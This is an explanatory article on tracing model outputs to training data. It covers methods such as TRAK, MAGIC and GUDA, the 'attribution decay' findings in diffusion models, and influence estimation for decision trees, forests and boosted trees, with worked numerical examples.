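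The proof assumes infinitely small training steps. According to Domingos, real steps are usually small enough for this to be a good approximation, but how far the result holds for larger steps was an open question. The proof covers training in random batches, and *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) notes that it still holds if the step size changes during training. Domingos thought a similar result probably applied to other variants of gradient descent but had not proved it.

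### Scoring the estimates against retraining

Different methods can give the same example very different scores, so researchers need a way to check them. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score, which tests how well a method's scores predict what happens when a model trains on only part of the data. A method that correctly measures how much each example matters should predict this well.

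Suppose there are four training examples, A to D, and a method gives them scores of 8, 4, −2 and 1 for some output. To predict the output of a model trained on only some of the examples, add up their scores. Then train a model on each of five subsets and compare:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 12 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
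| A, D | 9 | 2 | 0.70 | 3 |
| A, C | 6 | 3 | 0.75 | 2 |
| B, D | 5 | 4 | 0.60 | 4 |
| B, C | 2 | 5 | 0.40 | 5 |

The linear datamodeling score is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 1 + 1 = 2, so for five subsets the score is 1 − 6 × 2/(5 × 24) = 0.9. A perfect ranking would score 1, a random one about 0 and a reversed one −1. Because only the order counts, a method can score well even if its predictions are all ten times too large.

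Park and colleagues used 100 random subsets, each with half of the training data. They trained five models on each subset and averaged the outputs to reduce the effect of random variation between training runs. So the score measures how well a method predicts the effects of removing large random groups of examples, and it takes hundreds of training runs to calculate.

An obvious way to get a high score is to train on a great many subsets and fit the example scores directly to the results. An older method called datamodels does this. It is accurate, but it may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced, aims for similar accuracy from a handful of models. It works in five steps:

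1. Approximate the network near its final weights by a linear model, using each example's gradient as its input. This turns the problem into a logistic regression, for which statisticians already have a good formula for removal effects.
2. Shorten the gradients by multiplying them by a table of random numbers. This random projection roughly preserves how similar the gradients are to one another.
3. Apply the removal formula to the shortened gradients.
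4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and average the results.
5. Set the smallest scores to zero, on the assumption that most examples have little effect on any one output.

Across three image tasks and one language task, TRAK predicted the effects of retraining about as well as datamodels, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. Influence functions and TracIn did much worse. TRAK averages over several training runs because the differences between runs don't come from the data, so no attribution method can explain them. It therefore describes how a type of model tends to behave after training on certain data, not how one particular model behaves.

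The highest-scoring training examples were similar in meaning to the test examples, but they didn't necessarily contain the same facts. In the language task, a model judged whether a sentence answered a question. One test question was about the genre of the folk-rock group Lindisfarne. The training example with the highest TRAK score was about the genre of music at a nightclub called Junk and didn't mention Lindisfarne.

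### Calculating through a whole training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) ask how one specific model would have turned out with different data. They fix every random choice, including the starting weights and the order of the examples, so only a change in the data can change the output. This removes the part of the error that no method can avoid when those choices vary between runs.

MAGIC gives each training example a multiplier of 1, which would fall to 0 if the developer removed the example. It then works backwards from the finished model to calculate how a small change in each multiplier would affect the output, taking into account every later training step.

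In the one-weight run, for example, the output for x = 3 rises by 3 for each unit of the final weight. The last step, on (1, 1), lowered the weight by 0.08, so its effect on the output is 3 × −0.08 = −0.24. That step also shrank any earlier change in the weight by a tenth, because a higher weight would have led to a larger decrease. Each unit added to the weight before that step therefore raises the final output by only 2.7. The first step, on (2, 6), raised the weight by 0.8, so its effect is 2.7 × 0.8 = 2.16.

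Both numbers match the removal effects that retraining gave for the same run. The method is less accurate for larger changes, such as removing both examples. It then predicts an output of 5.16 − 2.16 + 0.24 = 3.24, but the untrained model gives 3.

For a real network, MAGIC has to recover the weights from every step in reverse order. Storing them all would take too much space, so it saves some and recomputes the rest. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on three tasks:

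- They trained ResNet-9, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10.
- They fine-tuned a 125-million-weight version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.
- They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, to follow instructions, training only a small set of added weights.

In each case Ilyas and Engstrom removed random parts of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predictions. With 1% of the data missing, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for the image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the estimates from TRAK and EK-FAC weren't of the right order of magnitude. MAGIC's scores fell as they removed more data, up to 20%.

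This is the best evidence that shared weights don't prevent accurate calculation. But the tests removed random groups, and 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so they don't show directly how well MAGIC predicts the effect of removing one image or all the work of one artist. The two language tasks cover only fine-tuning, so we can't use the results to identify which pretraining documents led to an output.

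Tracing one output with MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the image classifier, this took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. However, MAGIC has to repeat the calculation for every output, so tracing 1,000 outputs would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. TRAK and EK-FAC can reuse most of their work from one output to the next.

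MAGIC also works only if small changes to the data have smooth, predictable effects. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, and adapting them can take work. A simple fix is to train the model for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't trace outputs to the data used in those first steps.

### Where the errors come from

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues studied why methods that follow the training run make mistakes. They removed an example from one training step, repeated the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the actual effect with the estimated one. Their analysis doesn't cover MAGIC.

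They found that many methods use formulas for the wrong training procedure. The formulas assume plain gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its current gradient. Developers mostly use AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step for each weight separately. Removing an example therefore changes those averages too, and this affects later steps in ways that the older formulas leave out. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared the two on models trained with it. These are the rank correlations with the true effects for the largest and smallest step sizes they report:

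| Model | Step size | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Image network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Image network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
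| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula was better every time, but at the largest step size it still scored only 0.090 on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect of removing an example as a straight line when it is a curve. Rounding and other hardware effects added little. Larger steps make the straight-line approximation worse, and the errors build up over later steps, so the estimates were much better for examples used near the end of training. Documents used early in a language model's long pretraining run would presumably be among the hardest to trace this way.

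Deng and colleagues also found a way to estimate, without retraining, which scores are unreliable. In four tests on MNIST, their error estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. A developer could use such estimates to flag doubtful attributions, although nobody has yet shown that they work for large language models.

Gradient methods can now run on very large models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three of them, including EK-FAC, on models with up to 110 billion weights, using four graphics processors. They measured speed and memory in those tests, and checked accuracy only on models with up to about 7 billion weights. The speed tests also covered only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens each, while Chang and colleagues searched training data containing 365 million passages.

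## The case that many outputs have no single source

Even if a developer could calculate every removal effect exactly, the effects might all be close to zero for many outputs. On the third view of tracing, this usually happens when a model trains on a lot of data, and the problem is looking for a single source, not the method used to find it. If the output would have been much the same without any given example, no one example is responsible for it.

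### Redundant examples

The simplest reason an output can lack a single source is repetition in the training data. In the earlier example, two documents stated the same fact and either one was enough for the model to learn it, so each had a removal effect of zero. The same is true for any larger number of copies. The Shapley value instead gives each of k copies 1/k of the credit.

Let f be 1 if the model outputs the fact and 0 if it doesn't. The Shapley values of all the examples always add up to f for the full training set minus f for an empty one, which is 1 here.

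Removal effects have no such guarantee, and they can add up to too much as well as too little. If the model needs to see a fact twice and exactly two documents state it, removing either one erases the fact:

| Documents that state the fact | Documents the model needs | Removal effect of each | Sum of removal effects | Shapley value of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
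| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/1,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value doesn't identify a single source either. With 1,000 documents, each gets a thousandth of the credit, which might be a fair basis for payment. Calculating the value exactly also takes a great deal of computation, because it requires f for every subset of the examples, and 20 examples already have more than a million subsets.

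### Removing thousands of sources without retraining

Real training data are messier than k identical documents, so only an experiment can show how often removing a source makes no difference. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) reports such experiments on diffusion models, the dominant type of image generator. A diffusion model starts with an image of random noise. At each of many steps, a network predicts the noise in the image and the program removes some of it, until a picture appears. Researchers can give the same starting noise to two different models and compare the pictures.

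Measuring every removal effect by retraining would require training a new model for each source. Gradient-based estimates such as influence functions would take less computation, but Dai (2023) decided against them because researchers disputed what they measure and had no good standard for checking them on image generators.

Dai and Gifford instead built an ensemble of diffusion models, each trained separately on overlapping parts of the data. At each step, every model predicts the noise, and the ensemble uses the average. To remove a source, the researchers switch off all the models trained on it and generate the image again with the rest. A source can be a single image, all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist.

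The components have to overlap in such a way that removing one source never completely removes another. With four components and six sources, for example, each source can go into a different pair of components:

| Source | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | yes | – | – |
| B | yes | – | yes | – |
| C | yes | – | – | yes |
| D | – | yes | yes | – |
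| E | – | yes | – | yes |
| F | – | – | yes | yes |

Switching off components 1 and 2 removes A completely. B and D still influence the picture through component 3, C and E through component 4, and F through both. Any of the six sources can be removed this way without removing another, because each goes into exactly two components and no two sources have the same pair. If a seventh source went into component 1 alone, removing A would remove it too.

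Adding a few components lets an ensemble cover many more sources. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier preprint, describes ensembles that mostly had 22 components, each trained on about half the data. If each source goes into the training data of 11 components, there are 705,432 possible combinations. Testing every image in a collection of 50,000 would take 50,001 training runs by retraining, compared with 22 for the ensemble.

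The results would mean little if the ensembles generated poor pictures. On a standard measure of image quality, an ensemble and a single model trained on the same data rarely differed by much more than a factor of two, in either direction. Ensembles gave blurrier pictures when trained on little data, but ensembles improved relative to single models as the data grew.

### How influence shrinks as the data grow

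For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford removed each source in turn and measured how far the new version was from the original. They call the largest distance the counterfactual radius. If separately removing each of three sources changed a picture by 4, 9 and 2, its radius would be 9. A small radius means no single source made much difference.

The researchers trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and artworks. They then calculated the average radius for 25 to 100 pictures from each ensemble. The average fell as the training set grew, which is the attribution decay mentioned earlier. The decline roughly followed a power law, in which every tenfold increase in the data divides the radius by the same factor. The power law accounted for 85% of the variation between ensembles when the researchers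 compared pictures pixel by pixel, but only 59% when they used a network that compares what the pictures show. Much of the remaining variation may come from differences between the collections.

The decay also appeared when a source was a whole person or artist. One model, trained on 1,336 artworks, generated a picture whose closest match in the training data was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When the researchers removed all of Campin's works, the picture changed a lot. Another model, trained on 50,000 artworks, generated a picture that most resembled *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's works left that picture largely unchanged.

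Resemblance therefore becomes less reliable as the data grow, and Dai and Gifford measured by how much. They attributed each generated picture to the most similar training image, removed that image and generated the picture again. If the new picture still resembled the removed image more than any other, the attribution must have been wrong, because the image no longer had any influence on the model. They also corrected for matches that change by chance. Suppose the match stays the same in 30% of cases after they remove the matched image, and in 60% after they remove a random one. The estimated rate of false attributions is then 30/60, or 50%. The estimated rate rose almost continuously in two series of 62 ensembles trained on increasing numbers of handwritten digits or small pictures of clothes.

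A few pictures had a radius of exactly zero. In a normal picture, any change to the model is likely to shift some shades slightly, so Dai and Gifford looked for these cases with an ensemble that draws digits in pure black and white. Of the 3,731 digits it generated, 14 stayed identical whichever source the researchers removed. Each source was one of 190 random groups of images, so each removal took out about 316 of the 59,984 training images, which makes the result more impressive. But each component had trained on only a tenth of the data, so a removal switched off only about two of the 20 components, compared with about half in the main experiments. Removing a source therefore presumably changed the average prediction less.

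Fourteen out of 3,731 is only 0.4%, so the claim that outputs are "often" unattributable depends mostly on pictures that change slightly. How small a change must be to count is a matter of judgement, and in their preprint Dai and Gifford leave the threshold to the context. They also extend the power law to 100 million training images and predict that removing any one source would then make a barely visible difference. That is about 600 times as many images as in the largest experiment, so the prediction is quite speculative.

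### Checking for other explanations

The radius could shrink just because each source makes up a smaller share of a larger training set. One image is 1/256 of the smallest set but 1/8,192 of a set with 8,192 images. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided the handwritten digits into 96 random groups and removed one group at a time, or about 1% of the data. A group contained about three images in the smallest training set and about 85 in the largest. Removing about 85 images from the largest set changed the generated pictures less than removing about three from the smallest.

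Repetition in training didn't explain the decay either. In most experiments, the models made more passes through small training sets than through large ones, but the radius still fell when the researchers made the number of passes equal. It also fell for models that follow text prompts.

Averaging is a more serious worry, because it may dilute the influence of a source. If a source is in half the components, its effect on the average prediction is about half its effect on those components. This would make every radius too small, but it wouldn't explain why the radius falls, because the fraction of components that contain a given source is about the same for large and small training sets.

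A different problem with the ensembles might explain why the radius shrinks as the data grows. Switching off half the components to remove one source also takes some components away from most other sources, which changes the picture in ways unrelated to the removed source. Components trained on different halves of a large collection probably agree more than those trained on halves of a small one, so this unrelated change would shrink with more data, and so would the radius.

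Dai and Gifford responded by repeating the test without an ensemble. They trained one ordinary diffusion model on 256 handwritten digits, then retrained it once for each digit with that digit left out. They did the same with 1,024 digits, for a total of 1,282 models. The radius was again smaller for the larger training set, so the decay isn't just a side effect of averaging. However, this check used only small greyscale digits, at most 1,024 of them, and the results for larger collections all come from ensembles.

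The Dai and Gifford preprint also compares the two methods on 384 training images. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, the researchers listed the eight training images whose removal changed the picture most and the eight that resembled it most. The two lists shared at least one image for 272 pictures with an ensemble and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The two methods therefore gave similar results on this measure, although this doesn't show that they pick out the same images.

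Some evidence comes from larger models without averaging. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, retrained ordinary diffusion models from scratch without a random 40% of their training images (20,000 images for CIFAR-10). Given the same starting noise, the new models generated pictures strikingly similar to those from the original models. If a picture stays nearly the same without that many random images, it probably doesn't depend much on a typical one of them.

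### Sources that matter together

Serrà and colleagues also found that it matters which images they remove. To score the training images, they copy the finished model and train the copy to forget one generated picture, while continuing to train it on the original data so that it doesn't forget everything else. They give the highest scores to the training images that the copy then handles worse than the original model does.

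To test the scores, the researchers took 20 generated pictures and removed the top-scoring 2% of the training set for each one, up to 40% of the data in total. They retrained the model from scratch, generated the 20 pictures again, and compared them with pictures from a model retrained after random images were removed instead. On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen picture from the model with targeted removals had about a 90% chance of having changed more than one from the model with random removals. Useless scores would give 50%. Choosing the images to remove by resemblance, using a network called CLIP that compares what pictures show, gave 66%. On a collection of captioned photographs, the new method gave only 76% and resemblance gave 72%.

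Two per cent of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 images, so a generated picture can depend on a set of that size even if it hardly depends on any one image in it. Dai and Gifford removed only one source at a time, and they accept that their results don't rule out attribution to larger sets. But they doubt that improving such methods will ever make it possible to trace a picture to a single image, person or artist.

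They also use this distinction to explain how other researchers can keep reporting progress on attribution. Most tests of attribution methods remove large amounts of data at once. In the tests of MAGIC described in the previous section, the smallest removals were 1% of the training data. MAGIC's success is compatible with the decay that Dai and Gifford found, because a method can accurately calculate thousands of removal effects even if each one is too small to make a visible difference.

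Whether such an output has no source or thousands depends partly on what it means to be responsible. Dai and Gifford, citing David Lewis's work on causation, count a source as responsible only if the output would have been different without it. A well-known problem with this kind of definition is overdetermination. If two people start separate fires, and either fire would have burned down the house, then the house would have burned down even if only one of them had started a fire, but most people would still hold both responsible. The Shapley value fits that intuition better because it divides the credit between redundant sources instead of giving them none. *Diffusing the Creator* (2023) addresses the related question of who creates AI outputs, and argues that the creators are collectives in the first instance and that claims to creatorship come in degrees.

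In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai acknowledged to the artist and columnist Yavuz (2026) that the model wouldn't exist if every artist withdrew their work. He also found it ironic that, if training on other people's work counts as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

### Would the same happen in language models?

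Dai and Gifford tested only diffusion models, and MIT says it is an open question whether large language models show the same decay. Dai and Gifford suspect that the decay happens because the features that shape a picture appear in many training images, so other images can make up for a missing one. If they are right, the cause is the data rather than the type of model, and since text is also full of repetition, there is some reason to expect the decay in language models too. Even if it does occur there, we can't predict from the picture results how much text it would take, because the decay happened at different speeds for digits and for clothes.

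The conjecture also suggests that developers could make tracing easier by removing duplicates from the training data, which would leave fewer interchangeable examples.

### Rare and memorised examples

Some training examples have no substitute in the data. If only one document states a fact, removing it can have a large effect no matter how much other data there is. In 2020, Feldman and Zhang looked for similar cases in image classifiers by training thousands of models on random subsets of the data. For some test images, a single training image, usually a close lookalike, clearly raised the chance of a correct answer.

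Generative models can also memorise training examples and reproduce them closely. Dai and Gifford cite 2023 research showing that image generators trained on about a billion images could produce near-identical copies of some of them, at a rate of around one in a million. The radius falls only on average, so a large training set doesn't guarantee that any particular picture is free of copying.

Resemblance is good evidence of the source when a picture is a near-exact copy, but the removal effect of any single file may still be close to zero. If a famous photograph appears 500 times in the training data and the model reproduces it, removing one copy would probably change nothing, while removing all of them might stop the copying. Whether the output has a single source then depends on whether "source" means a file or a photograph. If the developer had removed the duplicates before training,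 the model would have been less likely to memorise the photograph. But if the model had memorised it anyway, the one remaining file would probably have had a large removal effect.

Removing every file of a work from the training data may not remove all traces of it. Yavuz asked Dai whether a model trained without any of David Hockney's work could generate something like his painting *A Bigger Splash*. Dai said any answer would be speculative, but that the model could if traces of the painting remained in the training data. Yavuz gives parodies and other derivative images as examples of such traces.

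### Removing a whole group

Asking what would happen without a whole group of examples may have a clear answer even when asking about each example doesn't. For instance, removing any one copy of a repeated fact has no effect, but removing every copy erases the fact. Adding up the effects of individual examples therefore doesn't give the effect of the group.

Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, developed a method for estimating group effects in diffusion models. The direct approach would be to retrain the model without each group, such as all the cats or all the pictures in one artistic style. GUDA saves time by using machine unlearning, a short extra round of training that tries to make a finished model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. It works in three steps:

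1. Make a copy of the finished model for each group. Train the copy to remove noise from the other groups' images exactly as the original model does.
2. At the same time, train the copy to treat noisy images from the unwanted group as if they were noisy versions of similar images from the other groups. If the model follows text prompts, train the copy to respond to a prompt in the unwanted style as the original model responds to the same prompt in another style.
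3. For a generated picture, compare how probable it is under the original model and under each copy. The group whose removal lowers the probability most gets the highest score. Calculating the probability itself would take too long, so GUDA uses a lower bound on its logarithm.

Murata and colleagues tested GUDA on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, such as cats and trucks, and on 16 artistic styles. They checked how often the highest-scoring group was the same as the one they found by retraining without each group:

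| Method | CIFAR-10 classes | Artistic styles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GUDA | 72.7% | 45.6% |
| Best gradient method tested | 71.6% | – |
| Visual similarity | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| Random choice | 10.0% | 6.3% |

GUDA was barely more accurate than the best gradient method on CIFAR-10, but it was much faster. It took about two hours to score 2,048 pictures, compared with 35 hours for the gradient method and 208 for retraining. It ranked the other groups less well, and its full rankings correlated at only 0.27 with those from retraining for CIFAR-10 and 0.24 for the artistic styles.

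The experiment on styles also covers only part of the training. Murata and colleagues started with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an existing image generator, and fine-tuned it on 60 styles. To find the effect of removing a style, they started again from the same generator and fine-tuned it on the other 59. The generator therefore still had anything it had learned about the missing style from its original training data.

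A ranking always puts some group first, even if removing that group would hardly change the image. The group has to be large enough for its removal to matter, and Dai and Gifford's results suggest that one artist's work often isn't when the training set is large. They note that one could instead treat the whole training set as a single source and correctly trace every output to it, but that would not be useful. Classes and styles fall between these two sizes, but a style may belong to hundreds of artists, so knowing its effect doesn't settle which of them to pay.

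The legal meaning of attribution decay is also in dispute. Dai and Gifford write that it seems to undermine a claim of access, which in a copyright case means that the alleged copier had the original work to copy from. Gifford told MIT that the models are creative and don't simply copy, which raises questions about fair use, whether their outputs can be copyrighted, and how to compensate authors. He thinks AI companies should change their models so they can show that an output doesn't derive from any one person or work. They could generate pictures until they get one with a small enough radius. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, is more concerned about losing a useful test. He says that if attribution worked, it would reliably show whether a resemblance came from copying or coincidence, but it will probably fail for the models people care about, so courts will need other ways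 to assess copying. On his reading, a small removal effect doesn't clear the company of copying. Yavuz points out that a company could win the argument about a particular output and still be liable for how it trained the model.

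## How far a decision tree can trace its predictions

Decision trees seem easy to trace because anyone with the training data can list the examples in the leaf that a new case reaches. The tree's prediction is an average of only those examples. But the training examples also determine which tests the tree uses, so an example outside the leaf can still affect the prediction.

### Leaf weights

A regression tree predicts a number, such as a price, by averaging the labels of the training examples in the leaf. One can write this as a weighted sum over the whole training set:

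prediction = w₁ × y₁ + w₂ × y₂ + …

Here y₁ is the first training example's label and w₁ is its leaf weight. In a leaf with n examples, each has a weight of 1/n, and every example outside the leaf has a weight of zero. The formula also works for yes-or-no outcomes if the labels are 1 and 0. In the loan tree, each of the ten borrowers has a weight of 1/10, and the weights of the seven who repaid add up to 0.7.

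Each term in the sum is an additive share. Calculating these shares for a network requires knowing how its weights changed throughout training, but for a tree it requires only the examples in one leaf.

Even inside the leaf, an example's share can differ from its removal effect. A borrower who defaulted has a label of 0 and adds nothing to the sum, but leaving that borrower out would raise the prediction from 7/10 to 7/9. If the tree's tests stay the same, an example in the leaf with label y has this removal effect:

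removal effect = (y − prediction) / (n − 1)

That is 0.3/9, or 0.033, for a borrower who repaid and −0.7/9, or −0.078, for one who defaulted. Removing a defaulter therefore changes the prediction more than twice as much as removing someone who repaid, even though the defaulter's share is zero.

### Examples outside the leaf

The tests don't always stay the same. Take a tree that can use only one test and has four training examples: (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 4.8) and (4, 10). The training program tries each place to split the data and picks the one with the lowest squared error, which it gets by squaring the gap between each label and the average in its leaf, then adding up the results:

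| Split | Labels on the left | Labels on the right | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After x = 1 | 0 | 0, 4.8, 10 | 50.03 |
| After x = 2 | 0, 0 | 4.8, 10 | 13.52 |
| After x = 3 | 0, 0, 4.8 | 10 | 15.36 |

The tree splits after x = 2. A new case with x = 4 lands in the right-hand leaf, so the prediction is the average of 4.8 and 10, or 7.4. The first two examples have a leaf weight of zero.

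If we remove the first example, (1, 0), and train again, splitting after x = 2 still gives an error of 13.52. But splitting after x = 3 now leaves only 0 and 4.8 on the left, and its error falls to 11.52. The tree therefore splits after x = 3 instead, so (4, 10) is alone in its leaf and the prediction for x = 4 jumps to 10.

Doing the same for each example gives these results for x = 4:

| Example removed | Leaf weight | Additive share | Removal effect if the test stays the same | Actual removal effect |
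| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.6 |
| (3, 4.8) | 1/2 | 2.4 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| (4, 10) | 1/2 | 5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

All four examples change the prediction by the same amount, but the leaf contains only two of them.

The change is also abrupt. If the developer gradually makes (1, 0) count for less instead of removing it, the prediction stays at exactly 7.4 until the example counts for about 0.42 as much as a normal one, then jumps to 10. An influence function measures only the effect of a tiny change in an example's importance, so it would give (1, 0) an influence of zero. When a network is trained by gradient descent, small changes in the data at least tend to produce small changes in the weights.

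A tree with four examples exaggerates how often a single example changes the choice of test. Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests*, point out that the gap between the best test and the second best is usually too large for one example to close. A change is more likely further down a tree, where fewer examples reach each test, so each has more influence.

### Forests and their nearest neighbours

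A random forest trains many trees and averages their predictions. In the standard version, each tree gets a random sample of the training data in which some examples appear more than once and others are missing. The feature used in each test also comes from a random subset of the features. An example's weight in the forest's prediction is the average of its leaf weights across the trees.

Suppose a forest has three trees, and the examples A, B, C and D have the labels 10, 6, 3 and 0:

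| Tree | Examples in the new case's leaf | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Weight of D | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | A, C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | A (twice), B, D | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 6.5 |
| Forest | – | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 7 |

Multiplying each label by its weight in the last row and adding the results gives 5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 7, the same as averaging the three trees' predictions.

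A training example gets more weight the more often it lands in the same leaf as the new case, and the smaller those leaves are. In *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, Chen and Shah (2018) therefore build on a 2006 observation by Lin and Jeon and describe forests as weighted nearest-neighbour methods that learn their own measure of distance.

A nearest-neighbour method with a fixed distance is better than a decision tree for tracing predictions to training examples. If the distance is, for example, the difference in income between two applicants, removing an example that isn't among the neighbours doesn't change the prediction. A forest of decision trees learns its distance from the training data, so removing a faraway example can change which others count as near.

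Forests also spread the weight over many more examples than a single tree does. Boström (2023), in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, counted how many training examples had a weight above zero. One dataset recorded how 4,200 chemical compounds divide between water and octanol, an oily alcohol. The forests predicted either the exact measurement or only whether it was at least average. The other dataset was the MNIST digits:

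| Task | Trees | Training examples | Average number with weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact measurement | 100 | 3,780 | 53.6 |
| Exact measurement | 1,500 | 3,780 | 322.5 |
| At least average or not | 100 | 3,780 | 566.3 |
| At least average or not | 1,500 | 3,780 | 2,050.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 500 | 63,000 | 5,846.9 |

With 1,500 trees, more than half of the training set contributed to a typical yes-or-no prediction. That share is higher than when trees predict exact measurements, because the leaves are larger. A tree can stop splitting once all the labels in a leaf are the same, which happens sooner when there are only two possible labels.

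More training data didn't always make the lists longer. When Boström increased the training set from 500 compounds to 3,500, the average length fell from 61.7 to 54.1 for exact measurements but rose from 306.8 to 560.5 for the yes-or-no task. So in the first task, a typical contributing example kept roughly the same weight as the data grew, whereas Dai and Gifford found that influence shrank in image generators. But Dai and Gifford measured the effects of removing examples, while Boström counted leaf weights, so we can't conclude that attribution decay doesn't occur in forests.

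Because 5,847 digits are too many to read through, Boström also tried using only the examples with the highest weights and scaling those weights to add up to 1. With ten images per prediction, the forest classified 97.4% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.2% for the full forest. For the chemical measurements, a forest that normally used about 138 compounds per prediction did just as well with 15.

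The shorter lists are exact for the modified forest because its final average uses only those examples. They are much less informative about the original forest, in which the top ten digits had only 4.8% of the weight. In both versions, the whole training set had already influenced the choice of tests.

### Boosted trees

Gradient boosting trains trees one after another, each predicting the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions to get the model's output. The trees therefore can't be treated separately, as they can in a forest.

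The four examples from before are enough to show the problem. The first tree splits after x = 2, as before. The second tree then trains on the remaining errors, and its best split comes after x = 3:

| Example | First tree | Remaining error | Second tree | Final prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| (3, 4.8) | 7.4 | −2.6 | −0.87 | 6.53 |
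| (4, 10) | 7.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 10 |

For a new case with x = 1, the model predicts −0.87. Without (4, 10), it would predict 0, even though (4, 10) doesn't share a leaf with the new case in either tree. In the first tree, (4, 10) raises the prediction for (3, 4.8), which creates an error there. In the second tree, (3, 4.8) shares a leaf with the new case, so that error lowers the new case's prediction.

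Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this the cascade effect in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*. It can continue through every later tree, and their models had up to 200 trees.

*Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues, 2018) presents two ways to trace an example's effect from one tree to the next. LeafRefit deletes the example from its leaf in every tree, then recalculates all the leaf values in order, using the new errors from each tree to update the next. LeafInfluence adapts the influence function to trees and calculates how each leaf value would respond to a small change in the example's weight in training. Both methods keep every test in every tree fixed, because otherwise they would have to consider every way the trees could change shape.

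For the single tree with four examples, LeafRefit would correctly find the removal effects of the two examples in the leaf and wrongly give zero for the other two. Sharchilev and colleagues found the same weakness on a dataset for predicting people's incomes. They took 2,000 training examples whose removal changed the structure of the trees and 2,000 whose removal didn't. They compared LeafRefit's ranking of the examples with the ranking from retraining, using a score that equals 1 when the tops of the two rankings agree perfectly. LeafRefit scored 1.00 when the structure stayed the same and 0.10 when it changed.

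LeafInfluence scored 1.00 for both groups, but on an easier evaluation. Sharchilev and colleagues compared its estimates with the effect of a change in an example's importance too small to alter any of the tests in the trees. That effect may bear little relation to the effect of removing the example, as the jump from 7.4 to 10 shows.

### Comparing estimates for boosted trees

Brophy and colleagues compared eight attribution methods using four popular boosting programs and 22 datasets, ranging in size from 768 buildings to 250,000 tweets. Two of the methods, LeafRefit and LeafInfluence, were so slow that they ran them on only the 13 smaller datasets.

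The study also introduced BoostIn, which adapts TracIn by treating each new tree as one step of training. BoostIn gives an example credit only when it shares a leaf with the case in question, and it ignores the cascade, so it would miss the influence of (4, 10) on x = 1. In return it is extremely fast. These are average times for scoring all the training examples for one prediction:

| Dataset | BoostIn | Retraining without each example | LeafInfluence | LeafRefit |
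| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 credit applicants | 0.03 seconds | 21 seconds | 48 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 4,601 emails | 0.5 seconds | 51 minutes | 1.8 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 30,000 credit clients | 0.2 seconds | 54 minutes | 9.3 hours | 9.8 hours |

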